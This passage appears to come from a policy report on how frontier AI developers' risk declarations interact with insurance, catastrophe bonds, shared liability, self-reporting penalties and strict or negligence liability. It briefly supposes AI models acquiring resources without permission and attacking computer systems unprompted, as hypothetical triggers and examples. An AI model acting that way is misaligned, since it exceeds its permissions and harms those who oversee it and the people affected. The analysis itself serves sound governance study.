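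Such a tax charges for use, regardless of risk. A popular recipe assistant would be taxed heavily, while a model that could design a pathogen would not be taxed at all if its developer used it only for research. To check usage, Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers first audit token counts from the outside, then fall back on average rates for the type of model, and inspect the model's workings only if both methods fail. Parts of that procedure might help verify declarations of inference compute, even if governments never adopted the tax.

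### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

An insurer has its own reasons to find out whether a developer's declaration is true. It can test the model before offering cover, require particular safeguards, raise the premium when the risk grows, and refuse to pay a claim if the developer broke the terms of the policy. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that insurers could take over part of a regulator's work this way. He works for an AI insurance start-up, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his historical cases are useful.

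In the 1970s, insurers of American nuclear plants had hardly any accidents to learn from. They estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be about right. The latest government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Trout concludes that insurers can price rare disasters reasonably well when they know they are covering them. However, he accepts that the pace of AI development is a real difficulty, since nuclear reactors changed slowly.

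Cyber insurance is a closer parallel. Insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires in which customers described their own security. They have recently begun scanning customers' systems continuously, with help from the cloud providers that host them, and requiring certain protections before offering cover. Insurers evidently did not learn enough from declarations alone. That seems relevant to a law under which a developer summarises its own risk assessments once a quarter.

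Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. One reason is that an insurer covering lawsuits can save money by hiring good lawyers as well as by preventing accidents. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout thinks disclosure laws reduce this problem because they make it harder for companies to hide incidents. He also argues that crude pricing is better than none. A premium based only on a developer's size would not reward better safeguards, but it would still rise as the developer did more of the risky activity.

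According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough insurance for lawsuits over harms much smaller than a catastrophe. If a government simply ordered developers to insure against catastrophe, the largest technology companies could set up captives, subsidiaries that insure their own parent. A captive is hardly an independent check, and smaller competitors would have to pay very high premiums or go without insurance. Trout would prefer a mutual, a non-profit insurer that developers own jointly and none controls alone. Failing that, he suggests that the government could require insurance and push insurers to offer it through a joint pool like American Nuclear Insurers, which covers some nuclear risks.

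Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes a scheme where investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them yearly interest. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the damage. The interest would include a surcharge tied to an independent index of the developer's safety practices. Before buying, investors would need developers to publish risk measures and accept outside audits.

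The price depends on the expected loss and on how much extra investors demand for taking an uncertain risk. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% of the fund a year and a risk multiple of four to six, so the interest would be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. That would pay for at most half of the smallest property loss that the American state laws count as catastrophic, just over $1 billion. The surcharge might still affect behaviour, because a developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if better safeguards lowered its rate from 14% to 10%.

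The weakest part of the plan is the event that triggers payment. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would trigger payment quickly but may be a poor sign of actual harm. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments about which model was responsible, but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Investors may also dislike a bond that is likely to fail just as their technology shares fall. AI Frontiers suggests that a lack of buyers might mean the risk is higher than developers have assumed. A less alarming explanation could be that nobody knows how to price the risk.

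### Sending the bill to others

Under shared residual liability, if a developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money to pay the damages, every other frontier developer would contribute to the rest in proportion to its own riskiness. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) takes the idea from state guaranty funds, which cover claims when an insurance company becomes insolvent. A formula using compute, parameter count and AI revenue would set each developer's share, much as the US deposit insurance agency uses a formula to set what banks owe.

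Suppose a disaster costs $50 billion and the developer responsible can pay $20 billion. Three rivals with riskiness scores of 50, 30 and 20 split the other $30 billion in proportion to their scores, so they owe $15 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion. If the riskiest had lowered its score to 30 by understating its compute, it would owe $11.25 billion and the other two would pay the difference. Each company therefore has a direct interest in whether its rivals declared honestly, and it probably understands their technology better than a government department does.

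Friedman expects companies to respond by sharing safety techniques, agreeing on audits or forming a mutual. He would add an antitrust exemption in case a court treated such agreements as collusion. One worry is moral hazard, where a company takes more risks because others will share the cost. His main answer is that rivals pay only once the responsible company has exhausted its own funds. Where bankruptcy would do more harm than good, he would allow rivals' payments to start earlier and treat them as loans.

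The formula uses compute, parameter count and revenue, which all measure size. A developer that doubled its spending on safeguards would not reduce its score, so the scheme would reward being small more than being careful unless the formula also included audited safety measures. The scheme also does very little if courts rarely find developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

US terrorism insurance spreads the cost more widely. As Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain, insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses and, after an attack, pay claims up to a deductible based on their premiums. Above a certain amount of damage, the federal government pays most of the rest. If the industry's total losses stay below a limit set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through surcharges on later commercial premiums. Businesses that had nothing to do with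 the attack therefore pay for it. That is reasonable for terrorism, because terrorists don't pay into the scheme, but it would be strange to make other businesses pay for damage caused by a developer's model.

Nuclear law is better targeted. If an accident at an American plant costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors contribute up to a fixed limit. This is close to what Friedman wants, and nuclear operators already watch one another's safety.

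Carpenter and colleagues recommend copying a different part of the terrorism programme. Once a year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and insurers estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combined a plane crash on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, the response rate is at least 90%, and the programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version would be a declaration duty for insurers, and would give them practice at estimating losses from disasters that have not happened. The exercise could inform a surcharge but would not impose one.

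A last model comes from banking, where international rules require the banks whose failure would do the most damage to fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. An equivalent for AI might require developers to keep more capital available for victims the higher their declared risk class. The money would be paid out only if something went wrong, but tying it up would still be expensive. Christoph mentions bank capital as evidence that regulators can tolerate imperfect risk weights. However, banks have also had strong reasons to make their assets look safer than they were.

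### When declaring is the cheaper choice

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) provides the standard economic analysis of whether people will report on themselves. In its model, people who have committed a harmful act can either admit it and pay a fixed charge, or stay silent and risk an inspection. Someone who cares only about the expected cost will admit the act if the charge is no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. With a $100 million fine and a 20% chance of being caught, the charge can be at most $20 million.

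A charge set at that level deters the act as well as the threat of inspection did, because the expected cost is the same. But the authority saves money, since it no longer has to inspect anyone who has confessed. People who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a larger one.

The same reasoning applies to a declaration with a charge attached. Let *s* be the cost of declaring, *q* the probability that the authority detects a developer that hides, and *F* the extra penalty it then imposes on top of *s*. A developer that only minimises its costs declares when

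s ≤ q(s + F), which is the same as F ≥ s(1 − q)/q.

Suppose a developer that declares must pay a $20 million charge, and one that doesn't has a 20% chance of being caught. If a caught developer must pay both the charge and a penalty, the penalty must be at least $80 million for not declaring to cost as much, on average, as declaring. If the law waived the charge for a caught developer, the penalty would have to be at least $100 million.

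The penalties for breaking declaration laws differ enormously by this measure. Here is the chance of detection at which declaring becomes the cheaper choice, with *s* still at $20 million, each penalty at its maximum, and the euro treated as equal to the dollar for simplicity:

| Penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| $1 million, for a first violation in the American states | 95% |
| $3 million, for a repeat violation in New York | 87% |
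| €15 million, for an EU developer with turnover of €500 million or less | 57% |
| 3% of turnover, for an EU developer with $10 billion in turnover | 6% |

The EU fine looks like a far stronger deterrent, but the figures are based on the Commission imposing the maximum. If a developer with $10 billion in turnover expected to pay only a tenth of the maximum, or $30 million, the necessary chance of detection would rise to 40%.

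The state penalties suit the current state laws better than the table suggests, because declaring under those laws costs so little. The Commerce Department estimated that its quarterly reports would have cost each company roughly $67,000 a year, at $200 an hour. With a $1 million penalty, filing paperwork of that cost is worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches just over 6%. If a legislature added a $20 million surcharge for declaring and left the penalty alone, the penalty would be useless, since a developer that hid would face an expected cost of only $4.2 million at a 20% chance of detection (0.2 × $21 million). The legislature would then get worse information than it has now, and much less money than it expected.

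New York's assessment can be tested in the same way. A company that fails to register can owe the unpaid assessment plus $1,000 a day, which adds up to $365,000 over a year. If its share of the assessment were $1 million, registering would be cheaper only if the chance of detection, *q*, were above 73%, or above 42% if the attorney general also won the $1 million penalty. For failure to register, *q* is close to one, because New York publishes the list of registered companies and it is widely known which companies with over $500 million in revenue are training frontier models.

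Kaplow and Shavell's model does not fit AI perfectly, because it assumes that people know what they did and that the act was harmful. Training a large model is lawful, and a developer may honestly not know that its model can do something dangerous. Kaplow and Shavell mention a similar case, a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is on the list of regulated toxins, as one reason people fail to report. They note that others underestimate the penalty, or know that they in particular are unlikely to be caught. A fine can discourage deliberate hiding, but it does much less about ignorance. It may encourage companies to test more, or to test less if the law penalises them only for failing to declare what they knew.

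They also point out that processing reports costs money. In their model, self-reporting saves the authority an inspection with probability *q*, but with probability 1 − *q* it adds the cost of processing a payment the authority would not otherwise have collected. If *q* is 20%, self-reporting saves money overall when an inspection costs more than four times as much as processing a payment. Frontier AI easily meets this condition, because investigating a suspected secret training run is expensive and there are very few forms to process.

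### Delay, reputation, employees and audits

A developer's real calculation includes more than charges and fines. Starting from the same hypothetical case, each row below changes one thing:

| What changes | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: s = $20 million, q = 20% | $80 million |
| Inspectors fail to recognise half the violations they examine | $180 million |
| Declaring delays release, at a cost of $30 million that hiding avoids | $230 million |
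| Exposure would cost $50 million in lost customers | $30 million |
| Inspections catch half of all hidden runs | $20 million |
| 50 employees know, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it | $19 million |

Delay discourages honest declaration the most. It raises the cost of declaring to $50 million, and a government that catches the company later can collect the $20 million charge but cannot impose the wait retroactively. This is a reason to keep reviews short. The incentive reverses if the authority can suspend an undeclared model. In this example, a suspension that cost the developer $230 million would be a sufficient deterrent without a fine.

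Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage declaring. Customers might leave a company that had hidden a dangerous model, which adds to the penalty, but they might also avoid a company that had truthfully declared one, which adds to *s*. Investors, however, could treat a place in the top risk class as proof that the company is at the frontier. Declaring might then do a company more good than harm, and officials would have to watch for companies exaggerating.

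The figure for employees assumes that 50 people each have an independent 1% chance of reporting, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Combined with the 20% chance that inspectors find the run themselves, this brings the chance of detection to about 52%. Colleagues do not decide independently, and a loyal team might keep quiet together. Even so, protecting whistleblowers, as SB 53 does, is probably cheaper for the public than any other way of raising *q* by that much. It is also hard to train a very large model without at least 50 people knowing about it.

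The effect of audits depends on whom the auditors visit. In Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme, the authority inspects only people who have *not* confessed, whereas the Illinois audits will examine companies that already accept that they are large frontier developers. Those audits usefully make it riskier to misdescribe safeguards, but they do nothing to find a developer that never registered, and they add to the cost of being in the class. An authority with a limited budget would want to reserve some inspections for companies with large clusters and no declared run.

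The authority should also let a company that hid declare late for less than the full penalty. Suppose a company that is caught must pay an $80 million penalty on top of the original $20 million charge, and new evidence has raised the chance of detection from 20% to 50%. Continuing to hide would now cost the company $50 million on average, so it would accept the original charge plus a late fee of up to $30 million. If the law imposed the full penalty on late declarations, the company would have no reason to come forward.

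### When the developer cannot pay

This assumes that the developer can pay the penalty. A start-up with $60 million in assets that hides its training run can lose at most $60 million, however large the fine. With a 20% chance of detection, its expected loss is $12 million, which is less than the $20 million charge it would face after declaring. Raising the fine has no effect, and declaring would be cheaper only if the chance of detection were above a third. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the threat of prison can help, and that the state need not imprison anyone if the threat persuades everyone to report. Biden's reporting order carried such a threat, but the state laws do not.

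Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes, and catastrophes make even very large companies judgment-proof. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $20 million, because it can lose no more than its assets. If money were its only concern, it would not spend $100 million a year on precautions, even if they removed the danger entirely.

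The best argument for charging in advance is that a premium, permit or capital requirement falls due while the company is still solvent, so the amount can reflect more of the possible harm than the company could pay for afterwards. The designs differ a lot in what they provide for victims. Insurance and bonds set money aside for them, but only up to the limit of the cover. Capital requirements increase the developer's own funds. Shared residual liability adds rivals' assets, though a share of a very large loss could bankrupt them too. Permits may discourage the activity, but they provide nothing for victims unless the government keeps the revenue for them.

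### Staying just under the line

A charge that begins at a threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it. Suppose the hypothetical $1 million permits apply only to runs above 10^26 FLOP, and that such a run needs permits for all its compute. A run of 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP would cost nothing in permits, while one of 1.01 × 10^26 would cost $10.1 million, which few developers would pay for 2% more compute.

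The usual remedy is to charge only for the compute above the line. The charge for the larger run would then be $100,000, with no sudden jump at the line. The developer would still gain by replacing compute that counts toward the charge with techniques that don't, such as distillation or heavier use of inference. A notification rule already gives it some reason to do this near the threshold, but a charge gives it a reason at every scale above it.

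Developers could also split a training run to stay below the threshold, as Christoph fears they will. Counting the compute of affiliated companies together would stop the crudest version, in which one group trains two halves of a model through two subsidiaries. An arrangement between separate companies, each training a component, would be harder to catch. But it would also be awkward to organise, and the savings would have to justify sharing valuable secrets.

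### Do charges favour large firms?

Critics of regulation often object that it protects the companies rich enough to afford it. A flat charge of $20 million is 4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. The larger company can also insure itself through a captive (an insurer it owns), pay a team to negotiate its risk multiplier, and outbid others for permits. If the government gave away permits based on past compute use, established developers would receive a valuable asset that newcomers had to buy.

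Much of this depends on how the charges are designed. Auctioning permits avoids giving them free to established companies. A permit fee rises with compute, and an assessment can rise with revenue. New York charges only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so small developers pay nothing. Trout notes that US law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but not from rules against boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily shut out a new competitor. These replies are fairly convincing for small companies building ordinary products, which would never reach the thresholds.

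Exemptions work less well for a well-funded start-up training a frontier model. Sparing it the charge helps competition, but it may have few assets beyond its chips and its model, and it would be among the first to run out of money after an accident. The developers with the best claim to an exemption on grounds of cost are therefore often those whose victims are least likely to be compensated. A legislature could exempt them from fees that fund the regulator but still require them to carry insurance, perhaps with a public subsidy for the premium in the early years. The start-up would then pay less than its larger rivals, but a solvent insurer would be responsible for its risks and would have a reason to check what it declared.

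## When does a declaration increase a developer's liability?

A legislature can apply a stricter liability rule to a class of models, so that the facts a developer declares help determine what a victim has to prove. Such rules have only been proposed for frontier AI. A declaration can also hurt a developer under existing law, because a victim's lawyers can show it to a jury.

### Strict liability unless the developer earns an exemption

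*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) ties a developer's liability to the class of its AI system. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He wants to stop companies from building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes compute reporting, compute caps, liability and licensing. He thinks legislatures could act on liability immediately, since developers are already liable for some of the damage they cause and clarifying the rule doesn't require detailed safety standards.

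Under the proposal in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, creating or operating a system with all three traits would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category that already covers blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers. The developer would be strictly liable for any harm the system did, jointly and severally with anyone else responsible. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre includes these personal penalties because he expects lawsuits to take years and end in payments too small to matter to such large companies.

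A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by claiming a safe harbour:

| Ground | Meaning | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Small | At least ten times below the caps, so no more than 10^26 FLOP in training and 10^19 FLOP per second in use | Credible estimates of both figures |
| Weak | Roughly, below human experts at its intended tasks | An approved safety case |
| Narrow | Built for a fixed and limited set of tasks | An approved safety case |
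| Passive | Hardly able to act or complete complex tasks without a person | An approved safety case |
| Guaranteed safe | Provably safe, or with negligible expected harm | An approved safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The developer would write it, and an agency or an agency-accredited auditor would have to approve it.

Under this scheme, a developer that stays silent remains strictly liable. Someone harmed by a large, autonomous model would no longer have to prove fault, and the developer would have to persuade someone independent that its model qualifies for the milder rule. This shifts the burden of proof, which none of the American state laws does for victims.

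The example company's 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP run is too large for the compute route. Smaller models derived from its model might also be too large, because Aguirre would count a teacher model's training towards its student's total. A student that used only 3 × 10^25 FLOP of its own would then have a total of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would leave out the teacher's training, so the same student could qualify under their count but not under Aguirre's.

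The compute route is also the easiest to abuse. A low estimate would spare the developer strict liability, and even honest estimates vary by a factor of two. The appendixes don't specify what makes an estimate credible or whether a false one forfeits the safe harbour. A false estimate would have to forfeit it, or a developer could understate its compute and keep the benefit. The main essay does propose regular reports for models above 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP per second in use. Developers would start with documented quarterly estimates and later attach cryptographic proof of the compute used.

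A separate system of tiers decides what a developer must do before training:

| Tier | Type of model | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
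| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Also above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The RT-4 prohibition would last until governments agreed internationally to lift the cap. Keep the Future Human treats GPT-4 as strong in generality but weak in the other two traits, which puts it in RT-1. Today's leading models can carry out long tasks as agents, so they would probably be in RT-3.

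Under the tiers, a company must classify a model before it exists. A developer might sincerely expect a model to have two strong traits, register it, and end up with an RT-3 model that it had no approval to train. The liability rule works better when a model turns out differently than expected, because it applies to the model the company actually built.

Aguirre doesn't think liability is enough, and calls it ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks. He would also let judges halt clearly dangerous work before anyone is hurt.

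### Strict liability with nothing to file

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, reaches strict liability without any declaration. The institute published it in July 2026 as a model bill for state legislatures. It applies to a developer that has carried out a training run above 10^26 FLOP and controls a model that works across at least two kinds of cognitive task and is capable of causing catastrophic harm. Such a developer is strictly liable if its model causes any of the following:

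- at least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months

The frontier developers that contributed to the model are jointly and severally liable, including the maker of a base model that another developer fine-tuned. A developer that releases a model's weights remains liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Independent businesses that only use, host or resell the model are exempt. Developers have no safe harbour and can't use contracts to pass their liability on to these businesses.

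The bill does not need a register because a court decides a model's class after the harm. By then the capability test is nearly settled, since a model that has killed 100 people was evidently capable of doing so. An earlier declaration would help a victim with the compute test. A company that had told the European Commission its run used 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP could hardly tell an American judge that it used less than 10^26. Without that declaration, the victim would have to get the figure from the company's records during the lawsuit, which is slower and more expensive but usually possible.

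A declaration can also affect the size of the award. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that fault still matters in practice under strict liability, because a jury that sees evidence that a company knew of a danger and ignored it can add punitive damages and tends to award more for pain and suffering. A frank risk report could therefore increase the damages a developer pays even where the victim doesn't need to prove fault.

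The ARCH Act probably wouldn't cover the $100 million attack on a hospital unless the outage counted as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But the act adds up property damage over a year, so it could cover eleven such attacks in a year, while the state declaration laws count only single incidents.

The Future of Life Institute's companion bill for smaller harms, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would classify frontier models as products. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would consider how the developer had tested and secured it and whether the developer had documented the known risks. The developer would have to keep its records for six years, including records of any decision to release a model despite a risk it had identified. If it couldn't produce them, the court could assume that they would have counted against it. The bill requires no filing with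 the government, but unlike a declaration duty alone, it makes missing records a legal risk for the developer.

### What a declaration proves in court

Negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. When a criminal has misused a product, a court will usually ask whether the maker could have foreseen the misuse. If it could not, the maker is not responsible for the harm the criminal caused. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that AI companies will find it harder to call misuse unforeseeable because many of them publicly acknowledge that it could happen. A declared risk assessment is a much more specific acknowledgement than a general warning about AI.

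Judges use foreseeability flexibly, so a judge could still shield a model developer from liability for an attack that the developer's own report had predicted. Some judges have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that anyone could have foreseen, because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society or hard for courts to manage.

A declaration can also show what care the company thought necessary. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If a company broke its own published framework, the victim's lawyers will probably argue that this is evidence of negligence too. The argument is weaker if the company had promised more than reasonable care required.

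Published test results have already come up in litigation. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a user's suicide, OpenAI pleaded that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, as shown by the company's published safety scorecard. The complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Ramakrishnan cites both filings. Relying on the scorecard invites the plaintiffs to examine how OpenAI produced it.

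Misrepresentation is a separate claim. The victim normally has to show that the company made a false statement, that the victim relied on it, and that this caused the loss. A hospital that chose a product because the model's system card described it as safe might be able to show all three, but a hospital attacked by a stranger using a model it had never heard of could not show reliance.

Breaking a state AI law could help to prove negligence, though probably not often. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat breach of a statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was designed to protect victims from the kind of harm they suffered. California's Evidence Code creates a presumption of negligence in such cases if the breach also caused the injury, but the defendant can rebut it.

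In SB 53, the California legislature found that safety depends partly on developers taking due care, which helps a victim's argument. But the act targets catastrophes, and the hospital attack is too small to be one. A missing report is also unlikely to have caused the attack. The argument would be much stronger if 60 patients had died in an attack that ran without meaningful human oversight, and the company had skipped a test its framework required. New York bars private suits over violations, but a victim may still be able to cite a violation in a negligence suit. A sceptical judge could use the bar as a reason to reject the argument.

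### One attack, three versions

Suppose the example company tested its model before release and found that it could break into a typical hospital network in 20% of attempts. Its engineers recommended a month's delay to build a better filter, but the company released the model on schedule. A criminal then used the model to shut down a hospital, at a cost of $100 million. The cases below share these facts and differ only in the company's public report.

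| | No declaration | True declaration | False declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the report states | Nothing | The 20% result and the existing safeguards | The model has no significant hacking ability |
| Could the company foresee the attack? | The hospital must find the internal results | Largely conceded | The internal results show that it could |
| Did it take reasonable care? | Open | Open, with the safeguards described in advance | Open, but the jury is likely to distrust the company |
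| Did the model cause the loss? | The hospital must prove it | The same | The same |
| Further exposure | Penalty for not publishing | Little, if the company did what it described | State penalty; possible punitive damages; misrepresentation, if the hospital relied on the report |

Without a declaration, the hospital's lawyers have to ask for the company's test results and know what to look for. If they find the engineers' recommendation, they have a strong case. If the company never ran the test, the lawyers need an expert to testify that a careful developer would have. Ramakrishnan thinks such experts may be hard to find, because many have worked at the leading companies, own shares in them or depend on them for access to models.

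The true declaration saves the hospital much of this work. Its lawyers know about the test before they file the suit, so the case can focus on whether it was reasonable to release the model without the better filter. The company also benefits, because it can show that it examined the risk openly and had safeguards in place. Whether the declaration helps the hospital or the company more depends mostly on how good the safeguards were.

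The false declaration is the company's worst option if the truth comes out, and a lawsuit is a good way to expose it. The company may still benefit from the false declaration if nobody sues or the criminal's use of the model is never discovered. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is small compared with a $100 million claim.

### When breaking a rule makes a product defective

In Europe, a breach of safety rules can do more for the victim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but courts must presume some of these in certain situations:

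- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- It also presumes a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if there was an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
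- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

A declaration helps a victim obtain evidence and can remove one of the developer's defences. A victim must present a plausible claim before a court will order disclosure. A published risk report makes that easier and helps the victim's lawyers identify which documents to request. Unless a member state has chosen otherwise, a manufacturer is not liable if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer that had already described the defect to the AI Office could not use that defence.

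It is less clear whether breaching the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would trigger the presumption of a defect. Skipping the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires might count as breaching a safety requirement. Failing to notify the Commission looks more like an administrative offence, because it doesn't make the model more dangerous.

The directive compensates only natural persons, so injured patients could sue under it but the hospital could not. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped the hospital, because it covered fault-based claims by any kind of victim. Under certain conditions, it would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the hospital would have to rely on its own country's ordinary fault rules.

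The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. Individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general could sue, but the bill doesn't list businesses, so the hospital itself probably could not. If a system breached an applicable product safety statute, a court would have to treat it as defective with respect to the risks the statute addressed. Compliance would be only one factor for the court to consider, so it would not necessarily protect the developer. Again, a missed filing may not count as a breach, because the bill's test is whether the product complied, whereas declaration laws regulate the company.

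The bill's rule on express warranties could matter more. It would treat any material, positive statement or promise about the product as a warranty. If a system card stated that the model refuses to help with attacks on hospitals, and the model then helped with one, an injured patient could sue for breach of warranty without proving that the developer was careless or dishonest. SB 53, by contrast, excuses false statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Under the bill, a developer would be safer describing test results than promising how a model will behave.

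The AI LEAD Act also creates a legal risk for developers that warn only the government. A victim claiming failure to warn would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. If the victim could obtain the company's copy of a confidential report to a state agency, it would be good evidence that the developer knew, and the report would not have warned the product's users.

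### Strict liability or negligence?

In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability because courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger it posed to others. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer carried out the usual tests, not whether it should have released the model at all. If the usual precautions are inadequate, as he thinks they are for advanced AI, a developer could take all of them, cause a disaster and owe nothing.

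Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law can apply to the decision to release a model. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's harmful behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

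This disagreement determines how an honest declaration of an unsolved danger would affect liability. Suppose a company declares that its model may attack computer systems without being asked, that nobody knows how to prevent this, and that it will release the model anyway. On Weil's reading of negligence, the company might escape liability because it had not neglected any available precaution. On Ramakrishnan's reading, the declaration would come close to admitting negligence. Ramakrishnan's reading seems more plausible for a danger this obvious, since a jury would probably not accept "we couldn't fix it" as a reason for selling the product. Weil's concern is more serious for moderate risks that the whole industry accepts.

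Weil wants courts themselves to classify frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that courts will do so, because judges rarely add to the list of such activities and usually don't apply this liability to makers of dangerous objects after a sale. Weil's rule would probably need legislation such as the ARCH Act.

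Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would suppress useful products. A developer would pay for all the harm its model did but collect only part of the benefit. A model that finds security flaws, for example, protects many organisations that never pay for it. Weil answers that if a product's benefits exceed its risks, customers should be willing to pay a price that covers both. That answer works only for benefits to customers.

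The other main argument concerns disasters that would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a company with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in damage and chooses between three levels of safety. The last two columns follow from his figures:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Company's expected loss if always liable | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
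| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, a company that cared only about money would choose the basic programme. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced one if it expected a court to accept that as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million and owe no damages. This partly supports Ramakrishnan's argument. But he thinks negligence would also give the company a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive programme. On these figures, if the court required that programme, the company would still save $140 million by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

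A company has less reason to declare its safeguards under pure strict liability than under negligence. It may win a negligence case by showing a record of good precautions, but under pure strict liability that record can only help to limit punitive damages.

Weil would use punitive damages to deal with harms too large for anyone to pay for. When a model caused a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would charge the developer for the larger risk as well. If there were 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, and a developer could pay at most $10 billion each time, the payments could cover a $10 trillion catastrophe. With only ten near misses, they could cover $100 billion.

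To set these damages, a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, and the developer's own risk assessment would be an obvious place to start. A company that had declared a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster might owe ten times as much as one that had declared one in 10,000. Declarations would then be far more expensive than they are now, and companies would have a strong reason to declare a low number, so courts would also need independent estimates.

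### Proving that the model caused the harm

The hospital has to show that the criminal used this company's model, which a declaration can't establish. The best evidence is usually the company's logs of what its customers asked the model to do. If the company released the weights, the criminal could have run the model on his own computers and left no such logs. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that victims often won't even know AI was involved.

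In a negligence case, the hospital must also prove that the company's carelessness caused the harm, which means showing that the better filter would probably have stopped this attack. A determined criminal might have found a way around the filter or used another model. Weil sees this difficulty as a further reason for strict liability, under which the hospital would only have to connect the model to the harm.

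Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole category of deserving victims. If a manufacturer gave no warning, some courts presume that the victim would have followed one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court went further and held that a jury may infer that negligence caused an accident if the act was negligent because it raised the chance of that kind of accident.

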